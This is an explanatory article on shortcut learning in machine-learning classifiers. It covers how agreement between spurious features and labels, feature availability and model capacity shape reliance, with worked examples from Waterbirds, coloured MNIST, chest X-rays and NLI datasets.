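# Shortcut Learning from Spurious Correlations: How Feature-Label Agreement and Model Capacity Affect Reliance

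## What is a shortcut feature, and what errors does it cause?

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model gives right answers for a reason that later stops holding. It mostly concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new inputs. In most training sets, some feature other than the object itself is correlated with the label, and a model that relies on it is using a shortcut feature. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a network can label pictures of cows quite well by detecting grass, but it will fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures in image recognition, language processing and medicine are symptoms of this one problem. Whether it occurs depends in large part on how often the shortcut feature matches the label in the training data and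 how complex a function the model can fit.

A standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on these pictures, and it labelled all of them correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new pictures with the same proportions of birds and backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

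### The terms, and the four groups

In a picture of a waterbird, the bird is the core feature, the part of the input that defines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, which matches the label in training but doesn't define it, so the match can fail at test time. Which part counts as core depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that someone who wanted to classify by habitat would treat the background as relevant and the bird's own features as spurious.

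Agreement is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. In the Waterbirds training set it is 95%. (Papers also call it predictivity, majority fraction or correlation strength.) A gull over the sea is an agreeing example, because the background points to the right label. A gull in a bamboo forest is a conflicting example, because the background points to the wrong one. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups:

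| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | agreeing, 95% of waterbirds | conflicting, 5% of waterbirds (56 pictures) |
| **Landbird** | conflicting, 5% of landbirds | agreeing, 95% of landbirds |

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on in place of the core feature. Reliance is how closely a model's predictions follow the spurious feature when the two features disagree.

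Researchers usually measure the damage by worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that for models large enough to fit all the Waterbirds training data, this group is waterbirds on land. It is also the smallest group, with 56 of 4,795 training pictures (1.2%). A 40% error rate there adds less than half a percentage point to the average error, so one network can be right 97.3% of the time overall and 60.0% of the time in its worst group.

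Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example. Every picture counts equally, and a rule that uses only the background already gets 95% of them right. A common remedy is reweighting, which gives each group the same total weight in the training loss, so each example from a rare group counts more. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about sixty times as much as a landbird in a forest.

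How a model handles the remaining 5% depends on its capacity, the complexity of the functions it can fit. Width, depth and nonlinearity set the capacity, and regularisation restricts it by limiting how closely the model fits its training data. An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example, including the exceptions. It can fit the exceptions by memorising details peculiar to each one, such as an oddly placed branch, that do not help on new examples. The ResNet-50 above had enough capacity to label even its worst group perfectly in training, but it still failed on many new pictures from that group.

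Another common test bed in this research is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. The ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 classified 94.8% of test portraits correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the group where it did worst.

Coloured-digit experiments take the handwritten digits of MNIST and add a colour that correlates with the digit's class, so shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev and colleagues (2021) trained a very simple model and a deep network on such digits. Both did poorly on ordinary digits without the colour cue.

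### Why a held-out test set misses it

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers detect overfitting by testing the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but are not used in training. A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on this test, because the spurious feature matches the label as often in the held-out examples as in the training examples.

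In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing once the researchers removed the link between position and shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Nothing in those pictures makes shape the better rule, even though it is the obvious choice to a person. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs pictures that differ systematically from the training set, which researchers call out-of-distribution data.

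The stars and moons are an extreme case, with agreement at 100% and no conflicting examples. With agreement at 95%, one held-out picture in twenty is a conflicting one, and a tester who knows the background of every picture can compute the error on those alone. A breakdown by group therefore gives more warning than the average over the held-out set. But testers often have no record of the spurious feature, or do not suspect it, and the conflicting examples may be too few to measure. To get enough of them in the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird equally over land and water, then weighted the results back to the training proportions whenever they reported an average.

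A network can have both faults at once. If it uses the background to classify most pictures and memorises the exceptions, it has learned a shortcut and overfitted the exceptions, but its average accuracy on held-out pictures can still be excellent.

### Why a spurious correlation is not yet a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a particular model uses it.

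Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, showed this with pictures made of two halves. The lower half held the core feature, the upper half held the spurious one, and the two matched in every training picture. After training, the researchers blanked out the upper half and measured the network's accuracy. When the upper half had shown airplanes and automobiles and the lower half coats and dresses, accuracy was still 98.95%, so the network had ignored the vehicles even though they predicted the label perfectly. When handwritten zeros and ones replaced the vehicles, accuracy dropped to 50.75%, about chance. Both networks scored above 99% on intact held-out pictures, so an ordinary test could not have revealed the difference.

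The spurious feature agreed with the label 100% of the time in both versions, so agreement cannot explain the difference. Murali and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the spurious feature was to learn. This is an aspect of what other researchers call availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. They define a potential shortcut as a spurious feature that is easier for the model to predict than the label, which makes ease of learning part of the definition. It seems cleaner to define a shortcut by the model's reliance on it and use experiments to find out why the model relies on it.

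A third definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), is that a spurious feature provides information about the target that the core feature lacks, in training but not in deployment. This suits cases where the core feature is noisy. If the bird is blurred, the background improves the guess, so using it is sensible given the training data. But the definition is too narrow for Waterbirds, where the species determines the label and the background adds nothing for a model that identifies the bird correctly. Networks rely on the background anyway, and experiments have found more reliance than the statistics of the data justify.

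### How the error depends on agreement at test time

Any test set mixes agreeing and conflicting examples in some proportion. If q is agreement at test time, then

test error = q × (error on agreeing examples) + (1 − q) × (error on conflicting examples)

This is arithmetic and holds for every classifier. It is useful for prediction when a new setting changes only the mix of examples, so that q changes but the two error rates stay fixed. Blurred photographs would change the error rates, and a background absent from training, such as a desert, might too.

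Take two invented models. Model A relies heavily on the background and errs on 1% of agreeing examples and 60% of conflicting ones. Model B relies on it very little and errs on 10% and 12%. When q is 0.95, model A's error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, which comes to 3.95%. The same sum for other values of q gives:

| Agreement at test time (q) | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.95% | 10.1% |
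| 0.5 | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 54.1% | 11.8% |

The two models do equally well when 60 − 59q = 12 − 2q, which gives q = 48/57, or about 0.84. A makes fewer errors above that value, and B makes fewer below it.

For each percentage point of agreement lost, model A loses 0.59 points of accuracy and model B loses 0.02. These slopes equal each model's error rate on conflicting examples minus its error rate on agreeing ones, a difference that is a useful measure of reliance. When there are only two labels, a wrong answer on a conflicting example always matches the spurious feature. A's answers therefore match the background in 60% of conflicting cases. B's match it in 12%, but B errs nearly as often when the background agrees, so most of its errors must have another cause, such as birds that are hard to see.

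Suppose a developer has both models and a held-out set from the same source as the training data, with q at 0.95. Model A's average accuracy on this set is about six points higher, so a developer who chooses by average accuracy will choose A. But in a setting where q is 0.1, A makes more than four times as many errors as B. More held-out data from the same source would not help, since it would only measure A's lead more precisely.

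Sagawa and colleagues trained two networks on Waterbirds. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, stopping the second network's training early. The ordinary network had a lower average error (2.7% versus 6.8%) but a higher worst-group error (40.0% versus 14.0%).

Tanaka and colleagues found a similar reversal outside image recognition. Their models use measurements of a mathematical problem to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on it. A model with access to all the measurements had an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for) of 0.85 on held-out problems. When the researchers stretched the problems' numerical scale in a way that does not affect how the two algorithms behave, its R² fell to 0.23. A model restricted to measurements that the stretching leaves unchanged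 had an R² of 0.45 both before and after.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In one of the best-documented medical cases, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports their tests on new patients from both systems and on patients from a third, the Indiana University network. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The hospital was therefore a strong spurious feature in the pooled training data.

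The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network trained on images from two hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from both. But a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana.

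An AUC of 0.815 at an unfamiliar hospital requires some ability to detect pneumonia, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they describe the network as having reached a good prediction "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The hospital cue most likely supplied the difference between 0.815 and 0.931. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly because of the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient. This proves that the cue is present in the images, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

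Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied the strength of the cue. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Share of pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
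| 10% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 50% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 90% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 99% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the split was even, the hospital carried no information about the disease, and the network did about equally well in familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. As the split became more uneven in either direction, performance on the familiar hospitals rose and a significant gap to Indiana opened. The decline in the Indiana column is less certain than it looks, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap, because every figure comes from patients kept out of training, and the researchers stopped training once performance on a separate tuning set no longer improved.

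Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the correlation between feature and label breaks down there, and some correlations hold nearly everywhere. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the cases without a drain, which are untreated and more dangerous.

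## How does reliance grow as the feature agrees with the label more often?

A spurious feature can be useful evidence when the core feature is noisy, as long as new data resemble the training data. To tell whether a network relies too much on a spurious feature, we first need to work out how much reliance the training data justify.

### How much reliance do the data justify?

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each point to one of two equally common labels, A or B. The core feature is right with probability p and the spurious feature with probability s, which is its agreement. Suppose also that the features are independent given the label, meaning that among examples with the same label, whether one feature is right doesn't depend on whether the other is.

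Now take an example in which the core feature points to A and the spurious feature to B. If the label is A, the core feature is right and the spurious one wrong, which has probability p(1 − s). If the label is B, the reverse has happened, with probability (1 − p)s. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

odds of A = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

Each bracket is the odds that one feature is right, so the best classifier follows the feature with the higher odds. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 (nine right for every one wrong). The classifier should follow it over a spurious feature with 80% agreement, which has odds of 4, but should switch to the spurious feature if its agreement is 95%, which gives odds of 19.

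| Agreement of the spurious feature | Its odds | Better guide in a conflict (core feature right 90% of the time) | How often that guide is right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | core | 86% |
| 80% | 4 | core | 69% |
| 90% | 9 | neither | 50% |
| 95% | 19 | spurious | 68% |
| 99% | 99 | spurious | 92% |

The justified amount of reliance therefore jumps from zero to total when agreement passes 90%. Below 90%, a classifier loses nothing by ignoring the spurious feature, because the weaker feature never changes the best answer.

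Percentages also make it hard to see how quickly the evidence strengthens as agreement approaches 100%. Going from 80% to 90% agreement raises the odds from 4 to 9, but going from 95% to 99% raises them from 19 to 99.

Real features vary in clarity, and a bird may be sharp in one picture and blurred in the next. The best classifier therefore combines the odds from the bird and the background in each picture, and its reliance on the background rises gradually as the background agrees with the label more often. If the core feature always determines the label and the classifier can always recognize it, the odds from that feature are infinite, and no agreement short of 100% justifies any reliance on the background.

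### When the spurious feature is the better guide

In a widely used version of coloured MNIST, the spurious feature, colour, agrees with the training labels more often than digit shape does. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label of a random 25% of the pictures, so that shape matched the label in 75% of them. They then coloured each picture red or green according to its final label. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

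The researchers chose the colour after flipping the labels, so colour and shape are independent given the label, and the odds rule applies. Shape is right 75% of the time, which gives odds of 3. If the two training sets are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time, which gives odds of about 5.7. The best classifier for such data therefore always follows the colour. It would be right 85% of the time under training conditions and 10% of the time at test.

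Small networks trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Networks trained on greyscale pictures reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling set by the flipped labels. The ordinary networks seem to have memorised some training pictures, since no rule based on shape and colour can be expected to beat 85%. They also seem not to have followed colour all the time, since that would have given 10% at test. If they classified the shapes correctly, 17.1% means that they followed colour in about nine of every ten test pictures where shape and colour pointed to different labels.

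This failure is severe, but the networks did not necessarily choose the wrong feature for the data they had. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Colour's agreement with the label differed between the two training sets, which was the only sign that colour was unreliable, and ordinary training averages over both sets. A method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to exploit this difference reached 66.9% test accuracy.

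### When the core feature is the better guide

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether a network follows a spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label better. As in the table above, the core feature was right 90% of the time. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the digits can detect. The other half carried a hard feature, which depends on how digits combine and which no weighted sum can detect. The hard feature was the core one and the easy feature was the spurious one, whose agreement with the label they varied from 50% to 100%.

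They trained five-layer networks on 256 strings, then measured how much the networks used each feature on strings where the other was uninformative. When the easy feature's agreement with the label was low, the networks used the hard one. As that agreement rose, they switched to the easy feature before it was as predictive as the hard one. They already preferred it at 80% agreement, although the hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. An inability to learn the hard feature cannot fully explain this, because the networks did learn it when the easy one was of little use.

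In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar sweep on pictures. They drew training sets of 1,200 pictures from Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on each set and tested it separately on pictures where the bird and background agreed and pictures where they conflicted.

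The bird agrees with the label 99% of the time, so under the odds rule a classifier should follow the bird over a conflicting background until the background's own agreement passes 99%. But as background agreement rose, the networks' accuracy climbed on agreeing pictures and dropped steeply on conflicting ones. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier changed far less. Hermann and colleagues saw the same pattern in CelebA portraits, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the spurious feature. Waterbirds is the cleaner test because the people who rated the portraits may have found smiling faces more attractive, in which case smiling is not clearly spurious.

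The optimal classifier identifies the bird and background in every picture without error, whereas a network has to learn to recognise both from pixels. Suppose that 1,200 pictures are enough to teach a network to recognise the type of bird only 85% of the time. For that network, the bird has odds of about 5.7, so a background with 90% agreement is the better guide. Some of the excess reliance may therefore be a sensible response to a core feature that the network recognises poorly. Hermann and colleagues attribute the excess to the background's greater availability, which fits this account.

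Language models can also depart from the statistical benchmark. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) compares a model's use of proxies, data fields linked to membership of a group, with that of a statistical learner given the same examples. In one set of twelve examples, the proxies happened to correlate negatively with the outcome (−0.33), yet the model relied on them 10.6 percentage points more than the learner did (95% interval 3.0 to 17.7). The model's reliance also stayed far above the learner's in sets of eighty examples where the correlation was exactly zero. Raising the correlation changed the model's reliance, but the changes did not match the learner's. Something other than the examples must cause a model to use a field with zero correlation, and associations from its earlier training are a plausible cause.

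### Is the rise gradual or sudden?

A simple theory predicts a gradual rise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network, one whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, trained to minimise squared error on examples that form clusters. In Waterbirds, for example, the pictures cluster largely by background. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of one cluster has the size

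weight = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of all examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within the clusters. The weight grows steadily with π, with no threshold.

Suppose two labels are equally common and the feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, so each agreeing cluster holds 47.5% of the examples and each conflicting cluster holds 2.5%. With m = 1 and V = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so the agreeing cluster counts about thirteen times as much. With V = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71, and with V = 0 they are equal. The larger cluster therefore dominates when the examples within a cluster vary a lot, but cluster size makes no difference when the small clusters are tight enough for the network to fit exactly. Lim and colleagues found the same dependence on variance in a small nonlinear network with two-dimensional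 inputs.

Experiments with deeper networks suggest that much of the increase in reliance comes at high agreement. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (a 2026 benchmark study) compares a baseline model with methods for reducing shortcut reliance, using test data in which the training correlation is reversed. On Morpho-MNIST, a set of modified handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial gain when the spurious feature agreed with the label in up to 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods improved the AUC by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and at 98% the differences between methods grew. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. This evidence is indirect, since a small gain could mean either that the baseline relied little on the shortcut or that the methods failed to remove it.

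Hermann and Lampinen also found a change inside networks that appeared only when agreement was high. They made pictures of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, and trained networks to name one of these, the target. They varied the probability that a second attribute matched the target from 10%, which is chance, to 90%. They then checked how well a simple linear classifier could read the second attribute from the network's internal activity. In AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, training generally made the second attribute harder to read or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same at most levels of correlation. The attribute became slightly easier to read than before training only at 90%. A network can represent a feature without relying on it, so these results don't measure errors. But the target always gave the right label in these pictures, so a network had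 no statistical reason to use anything else.

Part of the late rise in reliance is expected when agreement is measured as odds. An increase of three percentage points, from 95% to 98%, raises the odds of agreement from 19 to 49 and removes three-fifths of the conflicting examples.

### What happens at perfect agreement?

If agreement is 100% and the core feature is also always right, as with the stars and moons, the two features have equal odds, so the rule makes no prediction.

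Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which two attributes both predicted the label perfectly, but the networks did not represent them equally. When colour and shape were paired, colour was almost perfectly readable from AlexNet's internal activity and shape much less so. When shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to read. The order was the same in ResNet-50. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable attribute was harder to read after training than before.

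The networks preferred colour, then shape, then texture, which matched how easily each attribute could be read from untrained networks. When two features predict the labels equally well, a network therefore seems to rely on the one it can extract more easily from the start. The order of preference is not the same for all images. Hermann and Lampinen note that standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, unlike the networks trained on their artificial objects.

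### Does the share or the number of conflicting examples matter?

The same rate of agreement can leave very different numbers of conflicting examples. At 99% agreement, a training set of a thousand pictures contains ten conflicting ones, and a training set of a million contains ten thousand. The odds rule gives the same result for both because it takes the probabilities as given. A network has to estimate them from its training examples, and ten conflicting pictures may be too few for that.

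One reason is chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a yes/no feature that is unrelated to the label and takes each value half the time. The probability that it takes the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), regardless of the total size of the training set. That is 1 in 16 for five examples and 1 in 512 for ten. If pictures had a thousand such features, about 62 would be constant across five examples, two across ten, and almost certainly none across twenty. Similarly, when there are only five conflicting examples, a network can find many accidental ways to set them apart with little use of the core feature, though examples from other groups can rule some of these out.

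The share matters for a different reason: it determines how much the conflicting examples contribute to the average loss, however many there are.

Many experiments change both the share and the number of examples in which the feature conflicts with the label. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes one on celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. The researchers raised the number of conflicting examples from 500 to 2,000 in each of two groups, which raised their share of the training set from 10% to 40%, and worst-group accuracy rose. Because share and number increased together while the total stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

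*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) has a similar limitation. Networks did worse on average across groups when the data had a stronger correlation and two rare groups than when it had a weaker correlation and one rare group. Their worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10% in several cases, even though they often classified the rare training examples perfectly.

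#### A few hundred counterexamples in a large text collection

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that a tiny share can be enough. It studies models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS, a separate test set, contains pairs where it does not. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists."

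Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, less than 0.2%, have a first sentence that contains every word of the second without implying it. A BERT language model trained from scratch on MNLI scored 49.9% on the HANS pairs. Models first trained on large amounts of general text scored higher, from 62.5% for the smaller version of BERT to 77.1% for the larger version of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about ten times as much text.

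To find out whether the rare pairs were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and once the removals reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were near chance. Removing equal numbers of random pairs caused no comparable drop. Pretraining had helped the models learn from a small number of exceptions but had not made them immune to the shortcut.

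The number of exceptions needed varies by task, depending on how hard they are to learn. Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on detecting paraphrases, where pairs of questions with identical words usually mean the same thing. Of the 364,000 training pairs, 247 were exceptions. Pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6% on a test set of such exceptions, about the same as the 40.6% of a model trained from scratch. There were fewer exceptions than in MNLI, but they were also harder. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on the HANS pairs but had trouble reaching about 90% on the paraphrases. The paraphrase sentences were longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and had more complex grammar.

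#### Cues that appear in only a few examples

Every picture in Waterbirds has a background, but many other cues are missing from most examples. For those cues, agreement over the whole training set is not very informative. The relevant quantities are how often the cue appears and how often it matches the label when it does.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, or about 72. The model classified 77% of test reviews correctly with their original names. When the researchers put the "positive" actor into negative reviews, or the reverse, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of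 training reviews, the model misclassified nearly all test reviews whose actor conflicted with the label.

By the odds rule, much of this reliance is justified. If a model classifies about 77% of reviews correctly, the text gives it odds of about 3.3 on average. A name that has appeared dozens of times, always with the same label, is stronger evidence unless the text is unusually clear. Eshuijs and colleagues also tested less reliable names, each appearing in 0.1% of the training reviews. When a name appeared with its usual label 80% of the time (odds of 4), it still reduced accuracy on conflicting reviews, but only by 4 points.

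How much a network relies on a cue also depends on which examples contain it, even when the number of those examples and the cue's reliability stay the same. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) first trained a network on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its errors early in training to rank how hard each one was to classify. They then drew a line through the centre of each of 100 pictures from one class, using the easiest pictures in one version and the hardest in the other. At test they drew the same line on pictures from a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

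The network made almost none of these errors when the line was on the 100 easiest pictures, but many when it was on the 100 hardest. The number and share of pictures with the line, and the line's agreement with the label, were the same in both versions. The network can probably already classify an easy picture from the object, so the line does little to reduce the loss. On a hard picture, the loss stays high for longer, and using the line can reduce it.

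A weak correlation like this can be hard to notice. In another experiment, Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier to tell male from female faces, with eyeglasses on 10% of the male faces and none of the female ones. Introducing just a few men with glasses significantly reduced accuracy on women with glasses. Existing methods, which look for examples that a network learns unusually early, could not pick out the men with glasses even when half of the men wore them.

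Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small part of the training data that contains the few influential examples. They do not need to know what the spurious feature is or which examples contain it. Their university, NC State (2025), announced that this overcomes the problem "without causing significant adverse effects". However, discarding examples just because they are hard could backfire when the training set includes examples that conflict with the shortcut, because those tend to be hard too. In MNLI, Tu and colleagues found that the loss on these rare exceptions fell more slowly than the average loss, and that the models learned to resist the shortcut from them.

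The effect of removing the examples also depends on timing. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tests two ways to undo their effect on a network that has already learned the correlation. One continues training without the examples for as many epochs as the original training, and the other estimates their influence and subtracts it. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the spurious pattern about as much afterwards as before.

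## Why can a model prefer the less predictive of two features?

A model can prefer the less predictive of two features when that feature is easier to extract from the input. Hermann and Lampinen observed this preference in their networks. Hermann and colleagues designed synthetic data in which they could vary a feature's availability, meaning how easy it is to extract, separately from how often it agrees with the label.

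Availability is harder to define than agreement. We can measure agreement by counting examples, but how easily a feature can be extracted depends on the model as well as the data. Hermann and colleagues use "availability" for whatever makes a model use a feature more than a purely statistical account would predict. On its own, that definition is circular, because we would infer that a background is available from the fact that networks rely on it, then use its availability to explain why they do. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts the same two concepts, notes that availability is "much harder to uniquely define mathematically".

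Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a property that should make a feature easier to extract, varying it, and testing whether the model's reliance on the feature changes accordingly. *Sometimes less is more* uses features that depend on whether a string of k binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, with the length k as a proxy for availability. Hermann and colleagues instead vary the scale of a feature and the number of transformations that obscure it.

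### How the synthetic data work

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, a core feature z_c and a spurious feature z_s. Each feature is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ when y is +1 and −μ when y is −1. Its sign matches the label with probability Φ(μ), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of μ, so a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. A feature that matches the label 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that matches it 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04.

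The core and spurious features also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the core feature is unusually low for its class, the spurious feature tends to be low too, so the two often indicate the wrong class on the same examples.

The researchers then turn each pair into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random vectors of length 1. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a model can extract each feature with little interference from the other. The factors α_c and α_s are the amplifications. When α_s / α_c is 64, a one-unit change in the spurious feature moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the core feature. Amplification represents a larger range of values or many copies of the same value, as when thousands of background pixels are all blue.

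Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, and a model can cancel a 64-fold amplification by making that feature's weight 64 times smaller. The best possible classifier therefore makes the same predictions at every amplification, so if a trained network's predictions change with amplification, the cause must be the network or its training.

The second way to vary availability is nesting, which means passing a feature through a random network before adding it to the input. Each layer of the network mixes its inputs and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and +1. Each extra layer makes the feature's original value harder to recover.

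### How much reliance is optimal?

When both classes are bell curves of the same shape, the best classifier is linear. It adds up the two features with fixed weights and predicts the label from the sign of the total. With correlation r, the weights are proportional to

core weight = μ_c − r μ_s

spurious weight = μ_s − r μ_c

If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the spurious feature 85%, the core weight is 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04, or about 0.66, and the spurious weight is 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.27. The best classifier therefore gives more weight to the core feature. When the two disagree, it follows the spurious feature only if that feature's value is at least about two and a half times as large as the core feature's.

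For example, if z_c is 1 and z_s is −1.5, the total is 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26, and the classifier's prediction matches the core feature. If z_c is only 0.5, the total is about −0.07, and the prediction matches the spurious feature.

Here, adding the spurious feature to the core feature raises the best classifier's accuracy only from 90% to about 90.7%, because the correlation between them makes much of the spurious feature's evidence redundant. If the two features were independent within each class, accuracy would rise to about 95%. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the spurious feature falls to zero when its agreement with the label drops to about 78%. Below that, the weight is negative, because the feature is more useful for correcting the noise it shares with the core feature than as evidence of the label.

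To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test each network on 900 pairs of feature values, spread evenly over a grid that extends to three times the class means. They calculate how closely the network's predictions match the sign of the spurious feature and subtract how closely they match the sign of the core feature. The two features agree on half of the grid, and there the two terms cancel. If the model uses both features in the right direction, the score is therefore

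reliance = share of conflicts in which the model follows the spurious feature − share in which it follows the core feature

The score runs from −1, for a model that always follows the core feature, to +1, for one that always follows the spurious feature. With the weights above, the best classifier follows the spurious feature in about 16% of the conflicts on the grid and the core feature in the other 84%, which gives a score of about −0.67.

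Their shortcut bias is the difference between the model and this benchmark:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal linear classifier

A positive bias means that the model relies on the spurious feature more than it should, but not necessarily more than it relies on the core feature. One network in the study had a bias of 0.53. Against a benchmark of −0.67, that would mean following the spurious feature in 43% of conflicts instead of 16%. With that benchmark, the bias has to exceed 0.67 before the model follows the spurious feature in most conflicts. When the two features are equally predictive, the best classifier weights them equally and has a reliance of zero, so any positive bias means the model prefers the more available feature.

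### What happens as availability and depth increase?

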